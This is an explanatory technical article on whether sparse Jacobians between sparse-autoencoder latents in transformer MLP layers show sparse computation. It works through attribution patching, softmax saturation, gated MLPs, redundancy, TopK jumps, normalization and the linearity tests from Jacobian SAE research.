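# Does a Sparse Jacobian Show That a Neural Network's Computation Is Sparse?

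## What a sparse Jacobian measures and what it is taken to show

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. Developers choose the training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the algorithm those weights implement. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that work in this field must deal with the network's internal parts and must back causal claims with interventions on those parts.

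Much of this research produces a graph whose nodes are internal quantities and whose edges are the dependences between them. Researchers often decide which edges to draw by taking derivatives at one input. Most of these derivatives are close to zero, but that alone doesn't show that the network's computation has few connections. How much more evidence is needed depends on the shape of the functions involved.

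### Transformers, latents and sparse autoencoders

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Attention layers carry information between tokens: the vector at one position receives a weighted mixture of material from other positions, and the weights themselves depend on the vectors. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) treat each token on its own and apply the same function at every position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives that function in a common form:

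MLP(x) = ReLU(x·W_in + b_in)·W_out + b_out

Here x is the token's vector, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, b_in and b_out are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The ReLU's outputs are the layer's neurons. Without the ReLU, the layer's slopes would be the same at every input.

Neurons can make awkward nodes for a graph, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An alternative is to use the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates an activation vector x as a combination of a few learned directions. Its encoder computes s = φ(W_enc·x + b_enc), where φ is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries of s at zero. Each entry of s is a latent, and many latents match something a person can name, such as plural nouns. The decoder computes W_dec·s + b_dec, and the SAE is trained to bring this output close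 to x. One common choice for φ, called TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies public SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. These SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 latents at each token.

An SAE describes what a layer's input or output contains. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it doesn't describe the mechanism, because its latents are directions in the activations, while the weights and nonlinearities perform the computation.

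### The Jacobian between two sets of latents

To study an MLP layer's mechanism, *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson et al., 2025) trains one SAE on the layer's inputs and another on its outputs. Decoding the input latents, running the MLP and encoding the result gives a function from input latents to output latents. The Jacobian of this function at a given input is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output latent i changes as input latent j changes and the other input latents stay fixed.

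A made-up function with two inputs and two outputs shows how to read one:

y₁ = 2x₁

y₂ = x₂ + 5·ReLU(x₁ − 3)

At the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, the ReLU receives −2 and returns zero, and it goes on returning zero after any small change to x₁. The Jacobian at that input is:

| | slope in x₁ | slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 |

Half of the entries are zero. A diagram with one line for each nonzero entry would connect only x₁ to y₁ and x₂ to y₂.

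Real Jacobians are far larger. With about 32,000 latents on each side, the matrix has around a billion entries for every token. Almost all of them are zero whatever the MLP computes, because Farnik and colleagues use TopK SAEs and set up the calculation so that only latents active on the token can have nonzero slopes. They argue that switching on another input latent would make no sense, since the encoder never produces more than k active latents. With k = 32, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries can be nonzero, and any interesting claim about sparsity concerns how many of those are small.

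Calling an entry "small" requires a threshold, because the method does not push the slope between two active latents to exactly zero. Farnik and colleagues count the entries above cutoffs such as 0.01. A reader of *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the post that announced the paper, objected that this count depends on scale. Multiplying the MLP's output by a small constant shrinks every slope, so more entries fall below the cutoff even though the layer's connections haven't changed. The post's author largely agreed, and favoured dividing the Jacobian by a norm dominated by its largest entries. The percentage of near-zero entries is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the other entries.

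### Why researchers want few edges

In a graph whose nodes are latents, an edge means that one output latent depends on one input latent. Farnik and colleagues explain why they want few edges by analogy with programming. A programmer can usually make sense of a Python function that takes 5 arguments, but one that takes 32,000 would be nearly impossible to reason about, even if every argument had a clear name. In a part of the announcement post labeled as speculation, its author goes further and calls interpretability almost certainly doomed unless some description of the network has sparse connections.

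SAEs do not produce such a graph by default. Researchers usually train each one on its own layer, and Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) show in *SCALAR* that a concept with a single latent at one layer may split into several narrower latents at the next, or be absorbed into a related one. Each mismatch adds edges that come from the SAEs rather than the model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a circuit that follows an interpretable feature through an MLP layer can also become too large to handle, because the feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

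Farnik and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to include the Jacobian in the training objective. Their loss contains the two reconstruction errors and the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, so training favours pairs of dictionaries with few large slopes. The slopes become much sparser, and reconstruction gets only slightly worse. In the abstract, they then equate sparse computation with a sparse Jacobian, writing of "sparsity in the computation (formally, the Jacobian)".

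### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

The direct way to learn whether one part of a network affects another is to change the first part and see whether the second changes. Activation patching does this by replacing an activation with the value it had on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation (such as the output of one MLP layer) with the saved value, and checks how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift towards "Paris" is evidence that the patched component carries information about the landmark.

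Every such test costs a run of the network. Attribution patching estimates the result instead. Write a for the activation in the run under study and a′ for the saved value, and let F be the output of interest, for example the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Then

effect of the patch ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a

with the derivative taken before the patch. A single backward pass, the same calculation that supplies gradients during training, yields this derivative for every activation at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works out the saving for the language model GPT-2 XL. The model has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each of 100 token positions takes 120,000 runs. The gradient estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together cost about as much as four runs, so it is some 30,000 times faster. SAE latents outnumber heads many times over, and for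 them the difference is greater still.

A backward pass starts from one output, whereas a graph between two layers needs slopes for many outputs, but using derivatives still saves computation. Li observes that rerunning the model gives the exact answer for one intervention, while a matrix of derivatives gives an approximate answer for every intervention. For the MLPs in their experiments, Farnik and colleagues derived a formula for the Jacobian that needs only three matrix multiplications and a few operations that take little compute, so they can compute it at every training step.

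Nanda recommended using attribution patching to generate hypotheses for stricter tests to confirm or reject, and remarked that false negatives matter far more than false positives in this role. Later tests will reject a component that wrongly looks important, but nobody retests one that was wrongly dismissed. This is especially important for claims of sparsity, because a sparse graph consists almost entirely of negatives.

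### What a zero slope leaves open

One of the zeros in the two-variable function's Jacobian is a false negative. The zero slope of y₂ with respect to x₁ predicts that raising x₁ from 1 to 4 will not change y₂, but the ReLU then receives 1, and y₂ rises from 2 to 7. The difference of 5 between the true and predicted effects is the linearization error. The dependence of y₂ on x₁ is a missed edge, meaning that the slope is zero at the tested input but a larger change has a large effect. The other zero is correct because the formula for y₁ does not contain x₂, so no change to x₂ can affect y₁. The Jacobian alone cannot distinguish these two zeros. Some finite tests would also fail to distinguish them. For example, setting x₁ to zero leaves y₂ at 2.

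Trained SAEs contain many units in this position. A TopK latent whose score is just below the cutoff is zero, and it stays zero under a small enough change upstream. A larger change can lift the score past the cutoff, and the latent then jumps to roughly the cutoff value. Li zeroed single latents in five public pairs of TopK SAEs and found that the set of active latents at the next layer changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases.

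Farnik and colleagues concede in their discussion that a sparse graph implies a sparse Jacobian, but not the reverse. If an output does not depend on an input, its slope with respect to that input is zero everywhere. The slope at one point, however, constrains a function only near that point. Linear functions are the exception. Their slope is the same everywhere, so a zero at one point shows that the output does not depend on that input.

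Researchers measure local sparsity, which means that most entries of the Jacobian are near zero at a given input. Per-input sparsity is a stronger property. It requires that only a few edges matter on each input for finite changes as well as infinitesimal ones, though different inputs may use different edges. A fixed sparse graph is stronger still, because one small set of edges must account for the computation on every input in a stated range. The programming comparison relies on this last property, since a Python function with 5 arguments takes the same 5 on every call. A layer that used a few edges on each token, but different ones each time, could have a dense graph over a large body of text.

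The stated range matters as much as the number of edges. If x₁ never exceeds 3 on any text, the missed edge in the example is harmless, and a two-edge graph describes everything the function does in practice. The question is when local sparsity, which takes little compute to measure, supports either of the stronger claims over a range that someone cares about.

### Where researchers disagree

Farnik and colleagues hold that slopes are a good proxy in the case they study. In their tests, the MLP is mostly linear when rewritten in terms of the latents their method finds, so few units should be off at the tested input and switch on later. Their argument depends on choosing the right quantities as nodes, and that choice is disputed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that plain MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and uses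 gradients to trace circuits through them. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. This confirms that the neurons selected using gradients affect that behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining neurons do nothing.

Other researchers use finite interventions as the test of whether a component or connection matters. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat activation patching as the gold standard and trace most of the gradient method's error to nonlinearities in the network downstream of the patched component. Fillingham and colleagues built a benchmark that also relies on interventions. They rank the edges between two SAEs, cut all but the strongest n, and measure how far the model's output distribution drifts from the original as n falls. The ranking still uses gradients, averaged along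 a path of inputs, so it may place an important edge too low. Cutting that edge will still damage the output if the test prompts include some on which the edge matters. Interventions can also miss important components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe circuits in which either of two components suffices for the right output. Corrupting only one changes nothing, so a search that corrupts components one at a time misses both.

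In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) build sparsity into the model instead of inferring it from slopes. They train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, in the sparsest models all but about 1 in 1,000. They define an edge as a nonzero weight, so a missing edge is missing on every input. For simple tasks in Python code, their circuits are roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Those 9 edges are only the ones used for this task, and the circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues say that such models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and will probably never reach the capabilities of leading systems. Their attempt to use sparse models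 to explain existing dense ones is preliminary.

All sides accept that a slope only approximates the effect of a finite change. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues warn that many gradient-based methods give only a first-order approximation of the ideal attribution, sometimes a poor one, and they list efficient and accurate attribution as an open problem. They also acknowledge that the fast gradient estimates work well in practice. Researchers were still correcting these estimates in late 2026. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) appeared in October, and Li's correction for latents that switch on or off followed in November.

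## How gating and saturation hide dependence from slopes

A ReLU that is off at the tested input is the simplest source of missed edges. Attention, gated MLPs, SAE encoders and normalization layers are nonlinear in other ways, and a slope taken through them can be near zero even when a larger change has a large effect. It may also be far too large or have the wrong sign. Only near-zero slopes make a graph look sparser than it is, but the other errors matter to anyone who ranks edges by size and cuts the weakest.

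### Softmax attention

An attention head gives every position it can read a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two positions, the weight on one of them depends only on d, its score minus the other's:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

slope = weight × (1 − weight)

When d = 6, the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score by 8, d becomes −2. The slope predicts that the weight will fall by 0.02, but it falls by 0.88, to 0.12, and the head now reads mostly from the other position. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 45 because of saturation, which means that the function is nearly flat at the tested input and steep a little further away. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it.

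The softmax is also flat where the weight is close to zero. Most positions in a long text must have weights this small, because the weights add up to 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) calculate in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a position with weight α needs its score to rise by about log(1/α) for its weight to become large, at which point the weight is roughly one half. The required rise is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01 and 13.8 for a weight of one in a million. The slope shrinks in proportion to α, so it is about 10,000 times smaller for the second weight, although the required rise is only three times as large.

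How much this matters depends on whether activations from real text move scores that far. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched about 18,000 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models, then repeated the patches with all later attention weights held fixed. With the weights fixed, copying the whole activation vector from another input kept 90 percent of its summed effect, while patches along a direction trained to change the answer kept 61 percent. On these tasks, changes in attention weights contributed little to the total effect of ordinary patches and much more to that of optimized ones. Because these percentages are based on sums, some individual patches could still work almost entirely by redirecting attention.

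Near a tie, the softmax slope instead overstates the effect of a large change in score. The slope reaches its maximum of 0.25 at d = 0. Extrapolating from that slope, raising the score by 8 would raise the weight by 2, which is impossible, and the actual rise is about 0.5. The slope's sign is always right for a single score, since raising a score always raises its own weight.

### Gated MLPs

The MLP layers described so far apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models use gated MLPs instead, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from the same token vector. In a common version called SwiGLU, the neuron's output is

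y = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

The slope of y in u is SiLU(g), so it depends only on the gate g. It is zero when g = 0 and 2.86 when g = 3. While g stays at 0, changing u by any amount leaves y the same, so a graph for that one input may rightly leave out the edge from u to y. A graph meant to hold for every input must include the edge, because g is nonzero for other inputs.

A change predicted from the slopes can also have the wrong sign. At g = −1 and u = 1, the slope of y is −0.27 in u and 0.07 in g. A patch that sets both g and u to 3 raises y by 8.84, because it opens the gate and increases what passes through it. The slopes at the starting point predict a decrease of 0.25.

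Products can also make a slope overstate the effect of removing an input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, where a score is the product of a query and a key. If the query is 4X and the key is 5X, then at X = 3 their product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting X to zero lowers it by 180. The slope at X = 3 is 120, which predicts a fall of 360. The slope adds the effect of X through the query to its effect through the key, and for a complete removal this counts the same product twice. The slope is accurate for a small change. Lowering X to 2.9 reduces the product by 11.8, close to the predicted 12. For a doubling of X, the slope predicts too small a change, a rise of 360 when the actual rise is 540.

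Edin and colleagues correct for the double counting by halving the gradient wherever two such factors are multiplied, including in gated MLPs. Arora and colleagues use the same rule to trace their neuron circuits. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse when a component contributes much more to one factor than to the other.

### Whether sparse decompositions work worse on gated MLPs

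While a ReLU neuron is on, its slope is constant. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so a gated neuron outputs roughly g · u, and its slope in u keeps changing with g. It may take many latents to imitate this if each latent is either off or linear.

The evidence comes mainly from transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Dunefsky and colleagues compared them with SAEs trained on MLP outputs in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, none of which has gated MLPs. At equal sparsity, transcoders did as well or better in every case. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports the opposite in an appendix. In the 2-billion-parameter model, which has gated MLPs, transcoders damaged predictions more than SAEs did at the same sparsity.

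The appendix offers other explanations besides gating. Transcoders might scale badly to larger models, the newer activation function or other training details might help SAEs more than transcoders, or either team's code might contain errors. Dunefsky and colleagues also tuned their learning rate on transcoders, which may have put their SAEs at a disadvantage. However, the transcoders' advantage in their results seemed to grow with model size, which is weak evidence against poor scaling as the explanation.

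In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In one Gemma 3 model, they compared the transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP it imitates. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices agree up to scale and 0 when they are unrelated, was about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from latents that closely match a single MLP neuron, and the remaining latents together reached about 0.05. So a transcoder can approximate a gated layer's outputs even though its slopes mostly disagree with the layer's, and a sparse graph read from those slopes may describe the transcoder rather than the model.

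Shabalin and Piotrowski did not run the same comparison on ungated MLPs, so we cannot attribute the low similarity to gating. They also compared only slopes, not the effects of interventions. Their results do show that a gated layer can have a usable sparse description. Keeping only the most active neurons for each token and applying one trained linear correction preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the layer's output less accurately. The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found also come from a gated model, Llama 3.1 8B.

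The question remains open for Jacobian SAEs. A reader raised it on the announcement post, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, citing the Gemma Scope appendix and similar unpublished results. The post's author says that the released code handles GPT-2-style MLPs and would need different formulas for gated ones.

### Redundant inputs

A closed gate hides an input until something else changes. An input can also be hidden because another one already suffices. Take

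y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The ReLU receives −1 and returns zero, so y = 1 and both slopes are zero. Setting x₁ to zero leaves y at 1, and so does setting x₂ to zero. Setting both to zero takes y from 1 to 0. The function behaves like a logical OR, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's circuits with two sufficient components, so patching one input at a time fails just as the slopes do.

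This example comes from research on feature attribution, which divides a network's output among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) warned that gradients mislead where the local slope is zero, citing gated memory units in recurrent networks as a case. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used the function above, at the same point, to criticize both gradients and one-at-a-time perturbation. Its method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its value on a chosen reference input, so an input can receive credit even where the slope is zero.

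Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, formalized this complaint by requiring that if an input differs from a baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must receive some credit. Gradients fail this requirement on f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2 but has zero slope at x = 2. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages each feature's slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the change in that feature. In the OR example, with a baseline of (0, 0), both slopes are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Each input therefore gets a credit of 0.5, and the credits add up to the full change in y.

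Averaging along a line still misses some edges. Sundararajan and colleagues consider y = min(x₁, x₂) with the same baseline and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. They compare this with a method that gives each input half, and call the choice between them somewhat subjective. That is reasonable for sharing out credit, but zero credit for x₂ is a mistake when deciding whether an edge exists. A single patch that sets x₂ to zero would have found the edge, since it changes y from 1 to 0. The result also depends on the baseline. In the OR example, a line from (1, 0) to (1, 1) gives no credit to either input, because y equals 1 all along it.

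Redundancy also occurs inside attention, where Edin and colleagues call it self-repair. Suppose three positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and carry the values 1, 1 and 0. Removing the score of either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, which carries the same value, so the head's output stays at 1. Removing both takes the output to 0. In general, if sₖ is the weight on position k and gₖ is the slope of the model's output in that weight, then

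slope in the score of position j = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

When all positions with sizeable weights have nearly the same g, the differences are close to zero, and so is the slope in the score. The slope in the weight, gⱼ, may still be large, so the size of the slope depends on whether the researcher makes the score or the weight a node of the graph.

Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most influential 1 percent of attention weights. They found some on every input, with averages ranging from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the cutoffs they chose, but they also confirmed the effect by intervening on the flagged cases. Removing the two largest scores together changed the output by more than the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. The joint effect is not relevant to every question, however. Edin and colleagues point out that if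 an upstream change would alter only one of the scores, the small individual effect is the correct answer.

### Top-k selection

The SAE encoder adds a nonlinearity that is not part of the model. Suppose a TopK encoder with k = 1 has two latents, A and B, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. It outputs 2.0 for A and 0 for B. If B's score rises by 0.2, B's output becomes 2.1 and A's drops to 0, although A's own score has not changed. Before the change, the slopes of both outputs with respect to B's score were zero, so the Jacobian misses both edges. Raising B's score by only 0.05 would have changed neither output, so a finite test can also miss these edges if the change is smaller than the gap between the scores.

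The slope of an active latent can also be misleading. A's output has a slope of 1 in its own score, so lowering that score by 0.2 should reduce the output by 0.2. Instead, the output falls by the full 2.0, because A's score drops below B's.

Some SAEs, including those in Gemma Scope, use JumpReLU, which returns zero below a fixed threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. JumpReLU latents also jump, but one latent cannot displace another from the active set. Farnik and colleagues saw similar jump-like responses when they varied single latents in their own SAEs.

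If latents A and B represent similar directions, replacing A with B changes the graph of latents abruptly but may change the MLP's output only slightly. A missed edge between latents is therefore evidence against the sparsity of that graph, but its effect on the model's predictions may be small.

### GELU and normalization layers

GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU in place of ReLU. It multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Far from zero it is almost identical to ReLU, but in between it is curved, and it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Depending on the starting point, its slope can fail in any of the ways described above:

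| x before | x after | change predicted from the slope | actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 1.4 | −1.4 | −3.16 | −1.40 |
| −1.5 | 1 | −0.32 | 0.94 |

The starting point −0.75 is at the bottom of the dip, so the slope there is near zero and doesn't show the edge. At 1.4 the function is steepest, so the slope overstates the effect. At −1.5 the function is still descending into the dip, so the slope has the wrong sign.

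Normalization layers rescale the whole token vector before it enters the attention and MLP layers. RMSNorm, a common kind, divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all the coordinates. The vector (10, 1) becomes about (1.41, 0.14). If the first coordinate is set to zero, the result is (0, 1.41). The slopes at (10, 1) predict that the first output will fall by 0.01 and the second will rise by 0.14, but they actually fall and rise by 1.41 and 1.27. If a later unit adds the two outputs, the predicted change in the sum even has the wrong sign (+0.13 instead of −0.13). The errors are this large only when the removed part makes up most of the vector's length.

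Normalization also creates edges, because every output depends on every input through the shared divisor. Removing one component therefore amplifies all the others. Edin and colleagues treat this amplification as another form of self-repair and hold the divisor constant when they compute gradients. Researchers who study a single MLP can avoid these edges by starting after the normalization, as the Gemma Scope transcoders do, but a graph that runs from one layer's residual stream to the next has to include the normalization.

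### When training lowers the slopes themselves

Jacobian SAEs penalize slopes during training as well as measuring them, and a quantity that was a fair proxy before training may stop being one once it is optimized. Researchers have long documented this problem in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

Some defences make classifiers less sensitive by penalizing their slopes. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) adds the size of the Jacobian to the training loss, and justifies this with an approximation that holds for sufficiently small perturbations. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) notes that such penalties constrain the network only very near the training examples. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, 2020) warns that defences which minimize gradients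 during training can create a false sense of security, because attackers may still find damaging inputs by other means.

This failure is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues used the term for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients, and described several ways designers had produced the effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls it one of the most frequent reasons why a defence looks effective and then fails, and gives a saturated output softmax as an example. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which has a slope of 0.24 at d = 0.5. Multiplying d by 100 in this formula leaves every decision unchanged but reduces the slope at that point to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, even though lowering d by 0.6 still flips the decision.

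Unlike these defences, Jacobian SAEs keep the language model frozen, so training cannot give it new flat regions. One reader of the announcement post objected on these grounds that the method makes the autoencoders' computation sparse and not the model's. Training does leave the model's function unchanged, and changes only the set of directions used to describe it. For the active latents, the Jacobian is the product of the output encoder, the MLP's Jacobian and the input decoder. Since the SAEs must still reconstruct the activations, the MLP's Jacobian stays nearly fixed and training changes the encoder and decoder.

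Slopes can still fall without any loss of dependence. The simplest way is a change of scale, but fixing the length of the decoder directions prevents this. Inactive neurons provide another way. When a neuron is off, an input latent has zero slope through it and incurs no penalty, even if a larger rise in the latent would turn the neuron on. Training could therefore favour directions that act through neurons that are usually off over directions that act through active ones. The TopK step provides a third way, because the penalty covers only active latents and does not apply to influence on which latents become active.

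None of this shows that Jacobian SAEs exploit such gaps. Because the MLP is nearly linear in the learned basis, its slopes would miss little dependence, though the post's author grants that the penalty is probably an imperfect incentive and that the resulting graphs may miss important causal connections. The standard of proof is also lower than in security research, because an attacker searches for the worst possible change, whereas a graph of a model's ordinary behaviour has to hold only for the changes that real text produces. The training loss contains no term for finite changes, so measuring their effects provides a check that training has not directly optimized against.

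## Testing one layer by moving one feature at a time

Farnik and colleagues tested their own Jacobian SAEs by changing one input latent by a large amount while keeping the other inputs fixed. They then compared the resulting change in an output latent with the change predicted by the slope. The two nearly agreed for about 98 percent of the pairs they sampled. This is the most direct test of whether small slopes in an MLP layer mean small effects, but its implications for the layer's computation depend on the pairs that failed and on untested changes.

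### The function and its slopes

The function under test goes from the latents of the input SAE to those of the output SAE:

f_s(s) = e_y( f( d_x( τ_k(s) ) ) )

Here, s is the list of input latents, τ_k is a TopK step, d_x is the input SAE's decoder, f is the MLP, and e_y is the output SAE's encoder, which ends in its own TopK step. The MLP in this function receives the input SAE's reconstruction of the MLP's input, so anything the reconstruction leaves out is also missing from the graph.

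For the active latents, the chain rule gives the Jacobian in closed form:

J = W_y,enc · W₂ · diag(φ′(z)) · W₁ · W_x,dec

W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weight matrices, z is the vector of inputs to its neurons, and φ′(z) contains the slopes of the activation function at those inputs. Only the encoder rows and decoder columns of active latents enter the product, so J has k rows and k columns. The weights are the same for every token, so if the same two latents are active on two tokens, the slope between them can differ only because φ′(z) differs.

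All other slopes are zero by construction. The output encoder's TopK step sets the slopes of inactive output latents to zero. On the input side, the SAE has already zeroed all but k latents, so τ_k does not change their values, but it does set the slope with respect to every inactive latent to zero. Without τ_k, most of those slopes would be nonzero, because the decoder has a direction for every latent. The argument that the SAE never produces k + 1 active latents does not cover swaps, in which one latent switches on as another switches off. One token's latents differ from another's through such swaps.

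The training loss is

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) · Σ |J_ij|

MSE is the mean squared error of a reconstruction, and λ sets the weight of the L1 penalty on the slopes. With λ = 0, the method trains two ordinary SAEs. The closed form makes the penalty quick to compute. On Pythia-70m, training a Jacobian pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

### How sparse the slopes became

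Farnik and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using k = 32 and 300 million tokens of text. They then counted how many of the 1,024 possible entries exceeded various small cutoffs, and averaged the counts over 10 million tokens. The penalty reduced these counts sharply in every model.

Reconstruction got worse as λ rose, almost entirely in the output SAE. The best compromise was a λ of about 0.5 for the 410-million-parameter model and about 1 for the 70-million-parameter one. At these settings, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions slightly less well than ordinary SAEs. The latents' automated interpretability scores stayed about the same.

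As a control, the team repeated the procedure on transformers with randomly re-initialized weights, because ordinary SAEs had earlier received roughly equal interpretability scores on trained and random transformers. Trained networks had sparser Jacobians than random ones with either kind of SAE, and the penalty increased sparsity more in the trained networks. This suggests that sparse slopes partly reflect something the network learned. The control does not test whether the slopes predict the effects of large changes, and the comparison is also open to an objection about scale.

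### Rescaling a layer or changing its basis

A commenter on the announcement post, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the objection about scale to the comparison with random networks. If training only shrank an MLP's output, the trained layer would still count as sparser than the random one.

The paper anticipates a version of this objection and answers it with Lp norms. To compute one, raise the absolute value of every entry to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root. The higher p is, the more the largest entries dominate. Take a made-up Jacobian with one entry of 1 and a hundred entries of 0.1:

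| | L1 | L2 | L4 | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Every entry halved | 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Small entries cut to 0.01 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Uniform shrinking lowers all the norms in proportion, while a gain in sparsity lowers the first two and leaves the others nearly unchanged. Farnik and colleagues found that the penalty made the Jacobian in layer 4 of Pythia-70m slightly smaller overall, but most of the change was a gain in sparsity. The example also shows why the post's author decided against dividing by the L2 norm before counting. The small entries contribute half of the squared L2 norm in the original matrix, so the divisor falls as the matrix becomes sparser.

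The norms are a good answer to the question about the penalty's effect, but they do not settle the comparison between trained and random networks. The post's author agreed that this comparison needed more data and said it was not a central claim of the paper.

The same reader raised the harder problem that an edge can cross a cutoff without any change in the computation. Suppose an output latent has a slope of 0.004 in some input latent. If we stretch the model's activations fivefold along the output latent's direction and let later layers undo the stretch, the model computes the same function, but a retrained SAE would give that latent values five times as large. The slope would then be 0.02, above a cutoff of 0.01. Lp norms cannot detect this, because some entries grow while others stay the same.

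Basis effects of this kind also occur in practice. When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs, fewer than ten neurons or latents dominated the similarity score at many layers, because they aligned with the scaling weights of a normalization layer. The researchers had to remove that scaling to make the comparison informative. For Jacobian SAEs, one could multiply each slope by the input latent's value and divide by the output latent's value. The result does not change when individual latents are rescaled, though it still depends on which directions the SAE uses as latents.

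### Moving one latent through its range

The linearity test starts with the latents from a real token, picks one active input latent and one active output latent at random, and holds all the other inputs fixed. It then varies the chosen input from 0 to 5, or to its original value plus 1 if that is larger. This range includes removing the latent entirely and, because the median active latent has a value of 2.5, doubling a typical one.

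Farnik and colleagues sorted 10,000 of the resulting curves by shape:

| Shape of the response | Share | What the slope at the original value shows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88% | The effect of any change in the range |
| JumpReLU-shaped | 10% | The effect of changes that stay on the same side of the jump |
| Neither | 2% | Usually a fair approximation, since most of these curves bend slowly |

The share of linear responses was higher for Jacobian SAEs than for ordinary ones. This is evidence against the worry that the penalty favours directions that act through neurons which are off at the tested input, because such directions would produce bent response curves.

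In a second test, the team took a single large step, subtracting 1 from the input latent, and compared the size of the change in the output with the size of the slope. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the two nearly matched for 97.7 percent of 10 million pairs. In layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 97.5 percent of pairs matched, 0.4 percent were scattered outliers, and 2.1 percent were missed edges, which formed a distinct cluster with slopes near zero and large changes in the output.

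They come from a jump close to the starting point. The response curve is shaped like a JumpReLU. The output latent is on but close to switching off, and subtracting 1 from the input moves it into the flat region where it is zero. An MLP built from GELU neurons is continuous, so the jump must come from the TopK step in the output encoder.

Li provides separate evidence for this explanation, although his SAEs sit on either side of a whole transformer block rather than an MLP. He set single latents to zero, predicted the change in the next layer's latents from slopes, and divided the size of the error by the size of the true change. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a prediction of no change scores 1. The median error was 0.79 for a pair of TopK SAEs, but only 0.075 for a pair of ReLU SAEs at the same layers of the same model. The two pairs also differ in their training, but because the gap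 is tenfold, the selection step is the likely cause.

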